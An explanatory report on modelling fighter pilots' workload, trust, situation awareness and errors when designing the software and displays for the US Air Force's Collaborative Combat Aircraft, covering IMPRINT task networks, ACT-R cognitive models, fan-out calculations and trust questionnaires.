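# Modelling pilots' thinking, trust, communication and error when designing autonomous aircraft software

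## The pilot, the autonomous aircraft and what designers need to know about the pair

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly and fight alongside its crewed fighters. A pilot in one of the fighters tells a CCA what to do, and the CCA's onboard software works out how to do it. The pilot and the aircraft form a human-machine team, meaning one or more people and autonomous systems whose tasks depend on each other. Such a team can fail even when the software is good, because the pilot has limited attention, may trust the software too much or too little, and may misread what it is doing. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have methods for predicting and measuring these problems. Designers can use the results to decide what the software should do on its own, what it should show the pilot and when it should prompt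 the pilot for input.

A fighter pilot first directed one of the Air Force's new CCAs in flight in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot sent high-level directives to a single YFQ-44A, an Anduril prototype, whose software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Suppose the same pilot has four CCAs, two ahead and two further back with full loads of missiles. A new group of hostile aircraft appears on the F-22's radar. One of the forward CCAs no longer has enough fuel to reach its assigned position and get home, so a message on the pilot's tablet recommends sending one from the rear instead. The pilot has a few seconds to accept, refuse or ignore the recommendation while flying the F-22, staying out of range of enemy missiles and talking to a human wingman.

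### What the software decides and what the pilot decides

The Air Force splits a CCA's software into two parts. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the buying of fighters and advanced aircraft, described them in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a panel of Air Force officers. "Flight autonomy" keeps the aircraft flying safely, while "mission autonomy" supplies the tactics, roughly what a human pilot would bring to the fight. Both are autonomy software, which means any software that decides how an aircraft manoeuvres or carries out a task without moment-to-moment human control. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit works out how to use CCAs in combat, said on the same panel that his people treat the mission software much like a student pilot. It has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before they give it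 anything harder.

The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes CCAs as "battle managed" in teams, not "flown", and contrasts intent-based commands with the direct control that crews have over older remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot might name an area to patrol or a group to intercept, and the software picks headings, speeds and spacing. Commands go from the tablet over a data link to the mission software, and feedback comes back so the pilot can check that the CCA is doing what the pilot meant. Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with a given CCA in a day, so a pilot may take charge of one halfway through a task that somebody else gave it.

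In a second arrangement, software flies the aircraft the pilot is sitting in. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes a software-controlled F-16 that carried Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. A pilot who can leave the flying to software can attend to something else, such as directing CCAs.

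The two arrangements give the pilot very different evidence about the software. A pilot on board feels every turn and shares the consequences of a bad one. A CCA may be out of sight. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, pointed out in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that these aircraft could be dozens or even hundreds of miles away. Everything the pilot knows about a CCA that is out of sight comes through a data link and a screen, so a display that is good enough on board may show far too little for a distant CCA.

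### The CCA programme in early December 2026

Two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (a Y in front marks a prototype). The U.S. Air Force's June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, set a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) gives a newer goal of at least 500 by 2032. The Air Force buys the mission software separately, from a pool of six companies, and plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Operators' feedback affects how much it pays for that software, so vendors have a commercial reason to care how pilots' opinions of their product are measured.

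Testing has moved quickly, with setbacks. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. The type stayed grounded for about six weeks and returned with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By November, Shield AI's autonomy software had flown CCAs in formation and through tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

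The number of CCAs one pilot will direct is still undecided. Trevithick cites proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter, and finds the Air Force's current expectation unclear. The figure of eight comes from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 and wants to sell the equipment for controlling CCAs from it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*, a Lockheed manager described a pilot who flies their own aircraft and still deals effectively with four to eight CCAs. The October flight involved one CCA. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes an earlier exercise in Florida in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones. *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that Navy F-35 pilots have controlled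 several CCAs at once by tablet, but in a simulator.

Air Force officers have given differing accounts of the pilot's workload. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, then in charge of force design, said that testing and simulation supported larger ratios than the service had expected, and that fairly simple software had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively. *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, the Air & Space Forces Magazine article that reported his remarks, notes that the numbers are classified. A year later Jensen called the burden of managing the extra aircraft "quite high", though he expected it to fall as the software improved. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on training and simulation that a "massive cognitive load" was already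 overwhelming operators in real time. Trevithick reports that he also warned that linking all the sensors and aircraft could end up "drowning people in the data" unless the Air Force takes care. Cropsey wants pilots to face a fairly simple set of decisions, however complex the underlying machinery, and compared this to using a phone.

Kunkel and Cropsey may both be right, because giving orders to a drone can be easy even when the stream of data from every connected sensor is exhausting. The number of CCAs per pilot is also hard to interpret on its own. A pilot could plausibly direct eight that are following a set plan across empty sky, but lose track of two that need fuel decisions during a missile attack. Designers have to ask which tasks the pilot will have at which moment, and they need a vocabulary to describe those tasks.

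### Workload, awareness and mental models

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks demand. The tablet message about fuel takes up very little of the F-22 pilot's capacity on the way to the fight. During a hard defensive turn, the same message may require more than the pilot has left. Workload therefore depends on the person, the task and the moment, and nobody can determine it from the message alone.

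Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The pilot sees the fuel figure, understands that the CCA cannot both hold its position and get home, and expects a gap in the formation in about three minutes. A pilot can succeed at the first step and fail at the other two, a common problem with displays that show every number and leave the arithmetic to the pilot.

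A mental model is the pilot's idea of how the software behaves, which the pilot uses to predict what it will do. Suppose a pilot believes that a CCA flies home as soon as it loses its data link, but the software actually continues with its last order for five minutes. The pilot will then plan around the wrong position for the aircraft, even though nothing has malfunctioned. One remedy is to increase transparency, which is how much the software shows of its state, reasons, confidence and intentions. Showing the lost-link plan on the tablet before the link drops would correct this error, but it would give the pilot one more line to read.

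### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the software perform a task or acting on its advice. An F-22 pilot who feels confident that a CCA will guard the left flank trusts it, and one who stops checking that flank is relying on it. Designers need to distinguish two forms of reliance. In delegation, the pilot hands over a task unprompted, for instance by telling a CCA to watch the flank. In compliance, the pilot accepts a prompt or recommendation, like the one about fuel. Either may involve a handover, which is a change in who performs a task, from pilot to software or back.

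Designers have good reason not to treat pilots' reported trust in software as a forecast of how they will use it. In a study for the US Army, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), seventeen active-duty aviators managed four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust technology reported more trust in this automation. The kind of task and the workload at the time predicted how much they used it, but neither measure of trust did. A desktop simulation with seventeen people cannot rule out a modest link between trust and use, and no lives were at risk.

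Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in a given situation. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats it as the ideal end point of getting to know a system. A pilot with calibrated trust might leave formation-keeping entirely to the CCAs but double-check every target they identify when decoys are present, because the software keeps formation well but is poor at telling decoys from real targets. The goal is calibrated trust rather than more trust, because pushing pilots to trust CCAs more would do harm wherever the software did not deserve it.

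### Use, misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave the field its standard terms for the ways people use and misapply automation. Use is when a person voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or let the automation bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering how that affects the work left to people. An example would be a cockpit in which software makes all the interesting choices and the pilot repeatedly approves them.

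*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both kinds of user error from outside aviation. The first is over-reliance, which means accepting the software's output when it is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. The F-22 pilot makes the same error by approving the swap of CCAs when the fuel estimate behind it is faulty. The second is under-reliance, which means rejecting the output when it is right. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. The F-22 pilot makes this error by dismissing the message, and the CCA turns for home in mid-fight.

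High workload makes over-reliance more tempting. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* links over-reliance to a lack of attention for monitoring, and notes that busy people in high-stakes settings often knowingly rely on imperfect automation. This can be sensible, since a pilot with no attention to spare may do better with advice that is right nine times in ten than with no help. Distrust also adds to workload, because a pilot who keeps checking a reliable CCA does the work twice. Designers therefore need to consider trust and workload together.

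### Where trust comes from

Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a system when it is too complex, or the situation too unforeseen, for them to understand it fully. This applies well to a CCA because fighter pilots will not have read its code. Lee and See say trust comes from what a person knows about the automation's performance, process and purpose. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* summarises these as what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it.

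Pilots and officials talk about CCAs in much the same terms without using the labels. Jensen points to performance when he says pilots come to trust the aircraft by seeing it do what they expect over and over again. He points to process when he says he wants to question a CCA's software after landing, as pilots question each other in a debrief about why they did something. On purpose, Kendall recalled asking a group developing CCA tactics why pilots were not resisting more, and a young fighter pilot replied that "these things are going to save our lives", according to Defense News (2026). Purpose is the weakest guide to calibration, because a pilot who understands why the Air Force bought the aircraft can still be wrong about whether it can tell a decoy from a fighter.

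Trust also differs in how fast it can change. Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review that builds on Lee and See, divided it into three layers, which *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* defines:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. One F-22 pilot has always liked autopilots and another never has, before either has met a CCA.
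- Situational trust depends on present circumstances. The same pilot may accept a CCA's route over an empty range and question it at night among a hundred other aircraft.
- Learned trust is the pilot's evaluation of the system from past experience and from the current interaction. Two hundred good runs in the simulator raise it, and one near miss may undo a lot of that.

Designers can't change the first layer of trust, but they can allow for how much it varies among pilots. They can influence the second through displays and the division of tasks. Learned trust can go out of date in this programme because the software keeps changing. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's mid-flight. Jensen wants pilots to be able to report a fault after a sortie and fly with the corrected software the next morning. A pilot who has spent months learning how the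 old version behaves may then have trust and a mental model that no longer fit the aircraft.

### Three feedback loops, and why the pilot model comes early

Pilots trust the automation more or less depending on how they see it perform, and rely on it accordingly. *How Can I Trust You?* describes this cycle for drivers of automated cars. The software can also respond to the pilot, by taking on a task or holding back a message when it estimates that the pilot is overloaded. Testers change the software in response to test results. For example, the testers of the F-16 that carried Kendall used their flight data to run a million simulations and adjust the code overnight.

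Designers need some model of the pilot before these loops begin, because interfaces and divisions of tasks are hard to change once the software exists. Moving a single job from the pilot to the CCA can mean new behaviour to program, new displays, new tests and new training. The Air Force has made the mission software fairly easy to replace, but it wants one common interface across the different fighters, so a mistake there would affect all of them. Designers can't safely rely on asking pilots what they want, because pilots' preferences can change with experience. Helfrich told the February panel that the first pilots to try the interface wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, and especially once their own tasks became demanding, they asked to see less and preferred to give the CCAs broad "plays".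 If the engineers had frozen the design after the first sessions, it would not have matched what pilots wanted a few months later. A pilot model, a computable description that predicts workload, attention, trust or actions in a simulation, lets designers try out different divisions of work while a change still takes only an afternoon.

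## Predicting the pilot's workload before the cockpit exists

Designers can estimate a pilot's workload before the cockpit is built or the software is finished, if they know roughly what the pilot will have to do and how long each task takes. They usually build a task network, a map of the pilot's tasks that a computer can run as a simulated mission. A widely used program for this is the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), which dates from 1995 and received funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. Andrews (2020) used it to model a fighter pilot who commands three drones while flying and fighting, in *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

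### From a list of tasks to a workload curve

The work goes in this order:

1. List the pilot's tasks. The F-22 pilot flies, scans the sky, talks on the radio, watches the CCAs, gives them orders and answers messages on the tablet. Jobs that the software does belong on the list too, because the pilot may have to watch them.
2. Give each task a duration. Modellers use a range of times with a probability for each, since an average hides the slow cases. The times come from recordings, or from experts' estimates if nobody has done the task yet.
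3. Rate what each task demands. IMPRINT has separate scales, running up to 7, for sight, hearing, thought, speech, touch, fine hand movements and larger body movements.
4. Link the tasks in a network that fixes which task follows which, which can overlap and how likely each branch is. The pilots whose data Andrews used repeated about 12% of their commands, so the simulated pilot does too.
5. Run the mission many times. Each run draws new durations and takes different branches, so one run may have a radio call in the middle of an attack and the next may not.
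6. Find the peaks. At each moment IMPRINT adds up the ratings of every task in progress, which gives a curve of workload over the mission. The designer then looks up which tasks overlapped at the high points.

Andrews, like some earlier modellers, treats a total workload score of about 60 as the point where the pilot can no longer keep up. The ratings in the thesis can be applied to the F-22 pilot's fuel message. Deciding whether to override a drone scores 11.2 (6.8 for thought and 4.4 for sight), and the fuel decision is a similar task. On the way to the fight, glancing at the instruments and making small stick corrections score 21.2, so the message raises the total to 32.4. During an attack, the pilot may be countering the enemy's move (24.2), scanning the sky (11.2), taking in a warning (10.0) and listening to the radio (9.6). These add up to 55, and the same message raises the total to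 66.2, which is above Andrews's threshold.

The designer could change the software to hold the message until the turn is over, or to swap the CCAs itself and let the pilot cancel. Another set of runs would show how either option affected the peak in workload.

### A fighter pilot with three drones

Andrews took the inputs from an Air Force simulator study in which nine former military pilots each flew four air battles. In each battle, which lasted at most ten minutes, the pilot flew a fighter and commanded three drones by voice against four enemy aircraft. The durations and probabilities came from video of the 36 battles, and people who had helped develop the simulator estimated the demand ratings. In the resulting network, the pilot flies, commands the drones, uses the crewed aircraft to fight and listens to the radio in parallel.

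Across 1,000 simulated battles, an average of about two of the four enemies survived when the pilot had drones, and nearly all four survived when the pilot fought alone. The drones raised the pilot's average workload over a battle from 33.8 to 42.3. In the run that Andrews plots, workload passed 60 twice, both times because a radio call arrived when the pilot was already busy. Andrews concludes that a pilot can manage three drones if something can relieve the pilot of radio traffic during an attack.

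The higher peak, 61, came while the pilot was scanning the sky, checking on a target, steering and listening to the radio. The ratings for those four jobs add up to 60.6. Ratings for thought make up 34.2 of that, although no single one can exceed 7. Some of this is probably double counting, because the model rates steering once for the display and once for the stick, with 6.8 for thought each time. It's doubtful that a pilot thinks twice as hard because a task involves both.

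Andrews then varied how much the drones' software decided:

| How the pilot uses the drones | Drones surviving (of 3) | Enemies surviving (of 4) | Average workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | n/a | 3.78 | 33.8 |
| Steering orders, such as a turn of 45 degrees | 2.86 | 2.47 | 43.2 |
| Group orders, such as forming up and intercepting a target | 2.88 | 1.78 | 42.7 |
| Attack orders, with the software choosing the tactics | 2.92 | 1.42 | 42.2 |
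| A mix of all three, with the pilot staying out of the fight | 2.91 | 1.95 | 19.8 |

More capable software greatly improved the results of the battle but lowered average workload by only one point between steering orders and attack orders. Part of the improvement follows from Andrews's assumption that a pilot needs 40 seconds to direct a drone by steering orders, 10 seconds by a group order and 5 by an attack order, so a pilot with more capable drones gets through more attacks. The no-drone figure also needs careful interpretation, because the model's kill rates come from battles in which pilots could send drones instead of attacking themselves. Those rates are 11% per encounter for the pilot's own aircraft and 55% for a drone.

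The thesis recommends drones that can take all three kinds of order, partly because workload dropped in the last row. But the original model also had a mix of orders, with the pilot in the fight, and its average workload was 42.3. Taking the pilot out of the fight halved the workload. The workload figures therefore don't support the recommendation, though it may still be sound, since Andrews also argues that pilots need enough control to anticipate what the drones will do.

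Andrews checked the model against the simulator study. The average error was about 1% for the number of surviving drones and under 6% for the number of surviving enemies. The model's battles lasted 9.4 minutes on average and the study's lasted 8.6, a difference Andrews accepted because the confidence intervals overlapped. The model's durations and kill rates came from the same 36 battles it was checked against, so the agreement mostly confirms that the network fits together properly. The evidence would be stronger if the model had predicted battles it had not drawn on.

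Nobody checked the workload predictions. The pilots filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, but they all flew under a single condition, so Andrews could not test whether pilots felt busier in conditions where the model predicted a higher workload.

### What a single total leaves out

A simple sum treats all demands as interchangeable. If a designer moves the fuel message from the tablet to the pilot's headset, the total hardly changes, even though a pilot watching a missile may well be able to listen to the message but not read it. Multiple-resource models account for this by adding a penalty when two tasks need the same channel.

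Which kind of model works better depends on what the designer wants to predict. *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013), a review for NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, compared the two kinds across three experiments. People, usually with a private pilot's licence, flew simple simulators while also making decisions. Summed demand had an average correlation of 0.61 with the workload people reported and 0.42 with how much their flying got worse. For the multiple-resource model, the figures were 0.21 and 0.66. A total like the one in Andrews's thesis is therefore a better guide to how busy pilots will say they are than to whether they will fly badly. The multiple-resource model, with its penalties, is better for choosing between a tablet message and a spoken one.

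Workload is also harder to predict when one person supervises many drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of such supervisors, notes that IMPRINT's developers built it for other purposes and that its linear workload total needs replacing for this kind of work. Most of the alternatives do not seem to represent the work accurately either.

Task networks can also underestimate the workload of handovers. They normally remove a task's load from the total the moment the task ends, so giving a job to the software lowers the modelled workload at once. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, built IMPRINT models of a NASA test in which people juggle several cockpit-like tasks, and compared them with 120 participants in three experiments. Workload stayed raised for a while after a task changed between manual and automatic control.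 If designers plan to have CCA software take over jobs at busy moments, they should include that leftover load in the network. Otherwise, frequent handovers that tire a real pilot will look better in the simulation than they are.

### Simulating the pilot's memory and decisions

A task network contains only the errors and delays that the modeller puts into it. If nobody adds a branch where the pilot forgets an instruction, the simulated pilot never forgets one. A cognitive architecture is a program with general mechanisms for seeing, remembering, deciding and acting, and these mechanisms produce some errors and delays that the modeller did not add.

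The most common cognitive architecture in pilot modelling is probably ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational). *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) describes how it works. Separate modules handle vision, hearing, memory and hand movements, and each can take one request at a time and return one item. Knowledge of how to do things is stored as IF–THEN statements called production rules. In each cycle, the program picks a rule whose IF part matches the current situation and carries out its THEN part, which may include retrieving a fact from memory. Every fact has a level of activation, with some random noise, and retrieval fails if the activation is below a threshold.

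Suppose the simulated F-22 pilot heard ten minutes ago that one of the rear CCAs has a faulty radar. When the fuel message appears, a rule starts a memory search for facts about the CCA that the software recommends. By now the activation of the radar fact has faded. The pilot may retrieve it slowly, fail to retrieve it and approve the swap, or retrieve a similar fact about the other rear CCA. If this happens often in the simulation, a designer could include the radar fault in the fuel message.

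Modellers have tried to reproduce real errors this way. Wickens and colleagues describe a NASA exercise with data from 18 two-person crews, who made 12 wrong or missed turns while taxiing at a simulated Chicago O'Hare. In one ACT-R model, crews missed turns because the instruction had faded from memory, and took wrong turns because they recalled a similar instruction. In another model, crews had several ways to decide on a turn, and under time pressure they tended to use the faster, less accurate ones. Its errors were similar in kind to the real ones. NASA didn't ask the teams to predict how often errors would happen, so the exercise can't show whether ACT-R would predict the rate accurately.

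Stevens and colleagues modelled a simulated intelligence task in which eight people watched for a signal, searched a screen, searched radio channels and made a decision. Their model ranked the four parts correctly by both accuracy and speed. They estimate workload from how active the model's modules are, so they can trace a peak to a particular part of the task. The model's sharpest peaks came during the visual search and the decision, while harder radio channels produced the longest period of extra load. The model predicted a higher workload for the hard version of the task than for the easy one, but the participants rated both at about 60 out of 100. With only eight participants, it isn't clear whether this mismatch comes from the model or the sample.

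QN-ACTR combines ACT-R with a queueing network, so that requests from different tasks wait in line when they need the same module, which suits a pilot who is doing several things at once. *Modeling Pilot Flight Performance in a Cognitive Architecture* demonstrated an early version that could taxi and take off in the X-Plane flight simulator and produce figures for workload and situation awareness, though its developers had not yet compared it with pilots. In *Bridging Cognitive Modeling and Pilot Training*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since modelled take-off and landing in a Cessna 172 and found the simulated flying similar to data recorded from human pilots in the real aircraft. Comparison with real flights is better evidence than comparison with other simulator flights. However, take-off and landing follow a known procedure, and it would be much harder to write rules for an air battle,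 where the enemy chooses what happens next.

### Cost, data and suitable uses

The simplest alternative is a timeline. The analyst divides the time that tasks require by the time available, so two five-second tasks in a ten-second window give a workload of 100%. Wickens and colleagues report that Boeing used timeline software in certifying the 757, 767 and 747-400. They also cite a claim that pilots begin to drop tasks at about 80%, but note that it came without a data source.

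GOMS, another method that takes fairly little effort, breaks a procedure into steps as small as a glance or a button press, each with a standard time. *Analysis of Pre-Flight and Monitoring Tasks Using Cognitive Performance Modeling* applied a version of it to pilots' checks, monitoring and emergency responses. The researchers compared the resulting estimates of time and memory load with pilots' opinions of which tasks were hard.

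| Method | What it needs | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Task list and durations | Low; a spreadsheet will do | Ruling out designs with too little time |
| GOMS | A fixed procedure, step by step | Moderate; slow for long procedures | Comparing menus and checklists |
| Task network (IMPRINT) | Durations, probabilities and demand ratings | Moderate; more if the inputs need an experiment | Deciding who does what, and finding peaks over a mission |
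| ACT-R or QN-ACTR | Rules, facts and settings for memory, plus behaviour to fit them to | High; needs modelling and flying expertise | Studying one critical decision, including how it goes wrong |

It would make sense for a CCA programme to model the whole mission as a task network and use a cognitive architecture only for the few moments where an error would matter most. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes this split, with IMPRINT handling the sequence of tasks and ACT-R predicting how well the person does each one. Cognitive models take a lot of work to build, but that work may decrease. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines whether language models can help translate models for ACT-R and for Soar, another architecture. Even if this saves programming time, a translated rule that runs may misrepresent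 what pilots do, so it would still need to be checked against people.

### How often modellers check their predictions

Wickens and colleagues reviewed 187 references on computer models of pilots to find how many models had been validated, meaning that their predictions had been compared with real pilots' behaviour. Validation differs from verification, which confirms that a model runs as its developers intended. The review's main table counts 231 cases, because some models covered several topics, and 101 of them (about 44%) had some validation, though the closing discussion gives 36%.

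The validation rate varied a lot by topic. Modellers had validated about two thirds of the models of manual control, nearly as many models of where pilots look, and 3 of the 15 models of situation awareness. They had validated none of the seven models of communication, which matters to CCA designers because the overload peaks in Andrews's work came from the radio.

The review also looked closely at six topics, including error, workload and the use of automation. Across these topics, 37 of 93 cases had some validation, but only 17 had a numerical comparison, and none of the 17 error models did. Nine of the error models had passed a looser check, for instance that the simulated errors looked like the sort pilots make. That may be enough to alert a designer that a certain slip is possible, but it is little help in predicting whether a new display would halve or double the number of slips.

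One reason for the gap is that modellers tend to underestimate how long validation will take, leave it to the end of the contract and then run out of funds. Pilots and good simulators are also hard to book. Wickens and colleagues suspect that some researchers report only the results that agreed with their model, so even the validated models may look better than they are. They stress that an unvalidated model is not necessarily wrong, and that predictions for a cockpit that doesn't exist yet can still be useful.

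Their advice on validation applies directly to CCAs. Pilots should try at least two designs, and preferably more, and the analyst should check whether the differences between designs match the predicted ones. If a model predicts that a new display will cut errors by 30%, a simulator test of the old and new displays can check that, even with too few conditions to calculate a correlation. Andrews could not make this comparison for workload. Designers care about it because they are nearly always choosing between two versions of something.

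### Language models as stand-ins for pilots

A newer idea is to have a language model do the task and predict how hard a person would find it. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were writing an email, shopping on a mock website and solving a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version, a more complex version and a poorly presented one, for example with product names that appeared only under the mouse pointer. They then filled in NASA-TLX, and the model estimated their answers.

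The forecasts were best when the researchers told the model to imagine being a person and had it carry out the task first. The correlation with people's ratings then reached 0.83 for the chatbot task. But each correlation covers all six of the questionnaire's scales, so some of the agreement may come from easy guesses, such as guessing that typing takes little physical effort.

The model correctly rated both altered versions as harder than the ordinary one, but it did worse at ranking the two against each other, which is the comparison a designer would want. On the website, people found the poor presentation more taxing than the added complexity, and the model predicted the opposite. It also reversed the order for emails, although there the difference between people's ratings was only marginal. A cockpit designer relying on the model, with time to fix either a cluttered display or a complicated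 procedure, could choose the wrong one.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests a task closer to flying. It had 12 language models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, without the manual or a checklist. This measures how competent the models are as copilots, not how closely they resemble human ones. A model that completes every step correctly would poorly predict which step a tired pilot will skip. Before designers use language models to predict the workload of F-22 pilots, researchers need to repeat the Synthetic TLX comparison with military pilots, under time pressure, and with several versions of the same display.

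### How many drones can one person manage?

There is a much quicker calculation for the number of drones, known as fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked it out for people who direct robots. Let NT (neglect time) be how long a drone can be left alone, and IT (interaction time) how long it then needs the person's attention. Each drone takes up IT seconds out of every NT + IT, so the number that fills all of one person's time is

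FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a CCA can go 60 seconds without the pilot and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out, the number of CCAs one pilot can manage, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If the pilot also takes 15 seconds to get to the request and remember what that CCA was doing, interaction time (IT) rises to 30 seconds and fan-out drops to 60/30 + 1 = 3. The pilot can manage two fewer CCAs, even though each is as capable as before.

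Designers can also start with a proposed number of drones and use the formula to work out the times required. For eight drones, NT/IT must be 7. With 60 seconds of neglect time, the pilot would have about 8.6 seconds to notice a request, recall the situation, decide and give the order. If this takes 30 seconds, each drone would have to manage alone for three and a half minutes.

The interaction time is easy to underestimate. With Andrews's five seconds for an attack order and the same 60 seconds alone, the formula allows 13 drones, but the five seconds don't include the time the pilot spends watching the attack. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how many robots a person keeps active and how long each one stays active, then use the formula to calculate the interaction time.

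Fan-out assumes the drones are the person's only job, but a fighter pilot also has to fly. If the F-22 takes half of the pilot's attention, the five drones in the first example become two and the three become one. During a missile attack, the F-22 may take all of the pilot's attention, so the pilot can't manage any drones until the attack is over.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect times to find the largest team a person can manage, and calculations of this type depend on the robots and their tasks being independent. In combat, one new group of enemy aircraft can make all four CCAs need the pilot at once. At 15 seconds each, the last would wait 45 seconds before the pilot began to deal with it. The same enemies would shorten how long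 any CCA can safely be left alone, so a neglect time measured on a quiet range would be too long for combat.

A drone that can operate alone for 60 seconds helps the pilot only if the pilot believes it can. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can operate alone from the time its operator thinks it can. Its model predicted people's performance better than the two most common fan-out models, which overestimated it. A pilot who checks each CCA after 30 seconds instead of 60 has a fan-out of 3, although the software would allow 5. If the pilot waits 90 seconds, the CCA may do nothing useful for the last 30.

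## Choosing measures of trust, workload and awareness

A pilot who checks a CCA every 30 seconds, when the software could manage for 60 without a check, might distrust it, misunderstand what it is doing or simply have time to spare. Each explanation calls for a different design change, and counting the checks doesn't show which one is correct. Designers can learn more by asking the pilot, recording what the pilot does, or using sensors to record changes in the pilot's body.

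*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 measures of trust and sorts them into these three families. It argues that each family captures a different part of how a person comes to rely on a machine. Questionnaires capture trust itself, or how trustworthy the person thinks the system is. Behaviour shows how much risk the person accepts, which depends on the situation as well as on trust. Heart and skin measures can change with perceived risk as well as with trust. Finding out whether pilots will act on the fuel message therefore requires different evidence from finding out what they think of it.

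### Asking the pilot

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Because the checklist is long, testers usually give it to pilots after a run.

Many researchers reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all 12. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice in an online study in which 1,485 people watched and rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted acceptably only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate scores rather than as two ends of one scale. A pilot who is confident in a CCA's formation flying but suspicious of its target identification could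 score high on both, and a single average would make that pilot look indifferent. Reporting two scores requires no extra questions, so testers should report both. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that the checklist is less sensitive than some other measures and tends to attract positive answers.

Pilots answer the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for human-robot interaction) in percentages, such as how much of the time the system will be dependable. The full version has 40 items, and a 14-item version is better suited to software. Pilots answer before and after using the system so that testers can see how much experience has changed their view. The percentages are still opinions, and a pilot who puts reliability at 90% may have seen the software make only six decisions.

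The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items on how well the person understands the system and how well the system performs. A low score for understanding suggests a problem with the display or the training, while a low score for performance suggests a problem with the software. But pilots can only report how well they think they understand the system. A pilot who wrongly believes that a CCA flies home when it loses its data link would probably rate their understanding highly.

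These questionnaires normally ask about one system, but the F-22 pilot has four CCAs. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots distinguished between reliable and unreliable drones instead of rating the whole group lower. Testers should therefore ask about each aircraft, or at least about any that behaves differently. Pilots also have to remember how they felt, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias among the limits of questionnaires. A pilot whose run ended with a near miss, for example, may judge the whole run by its last minute.

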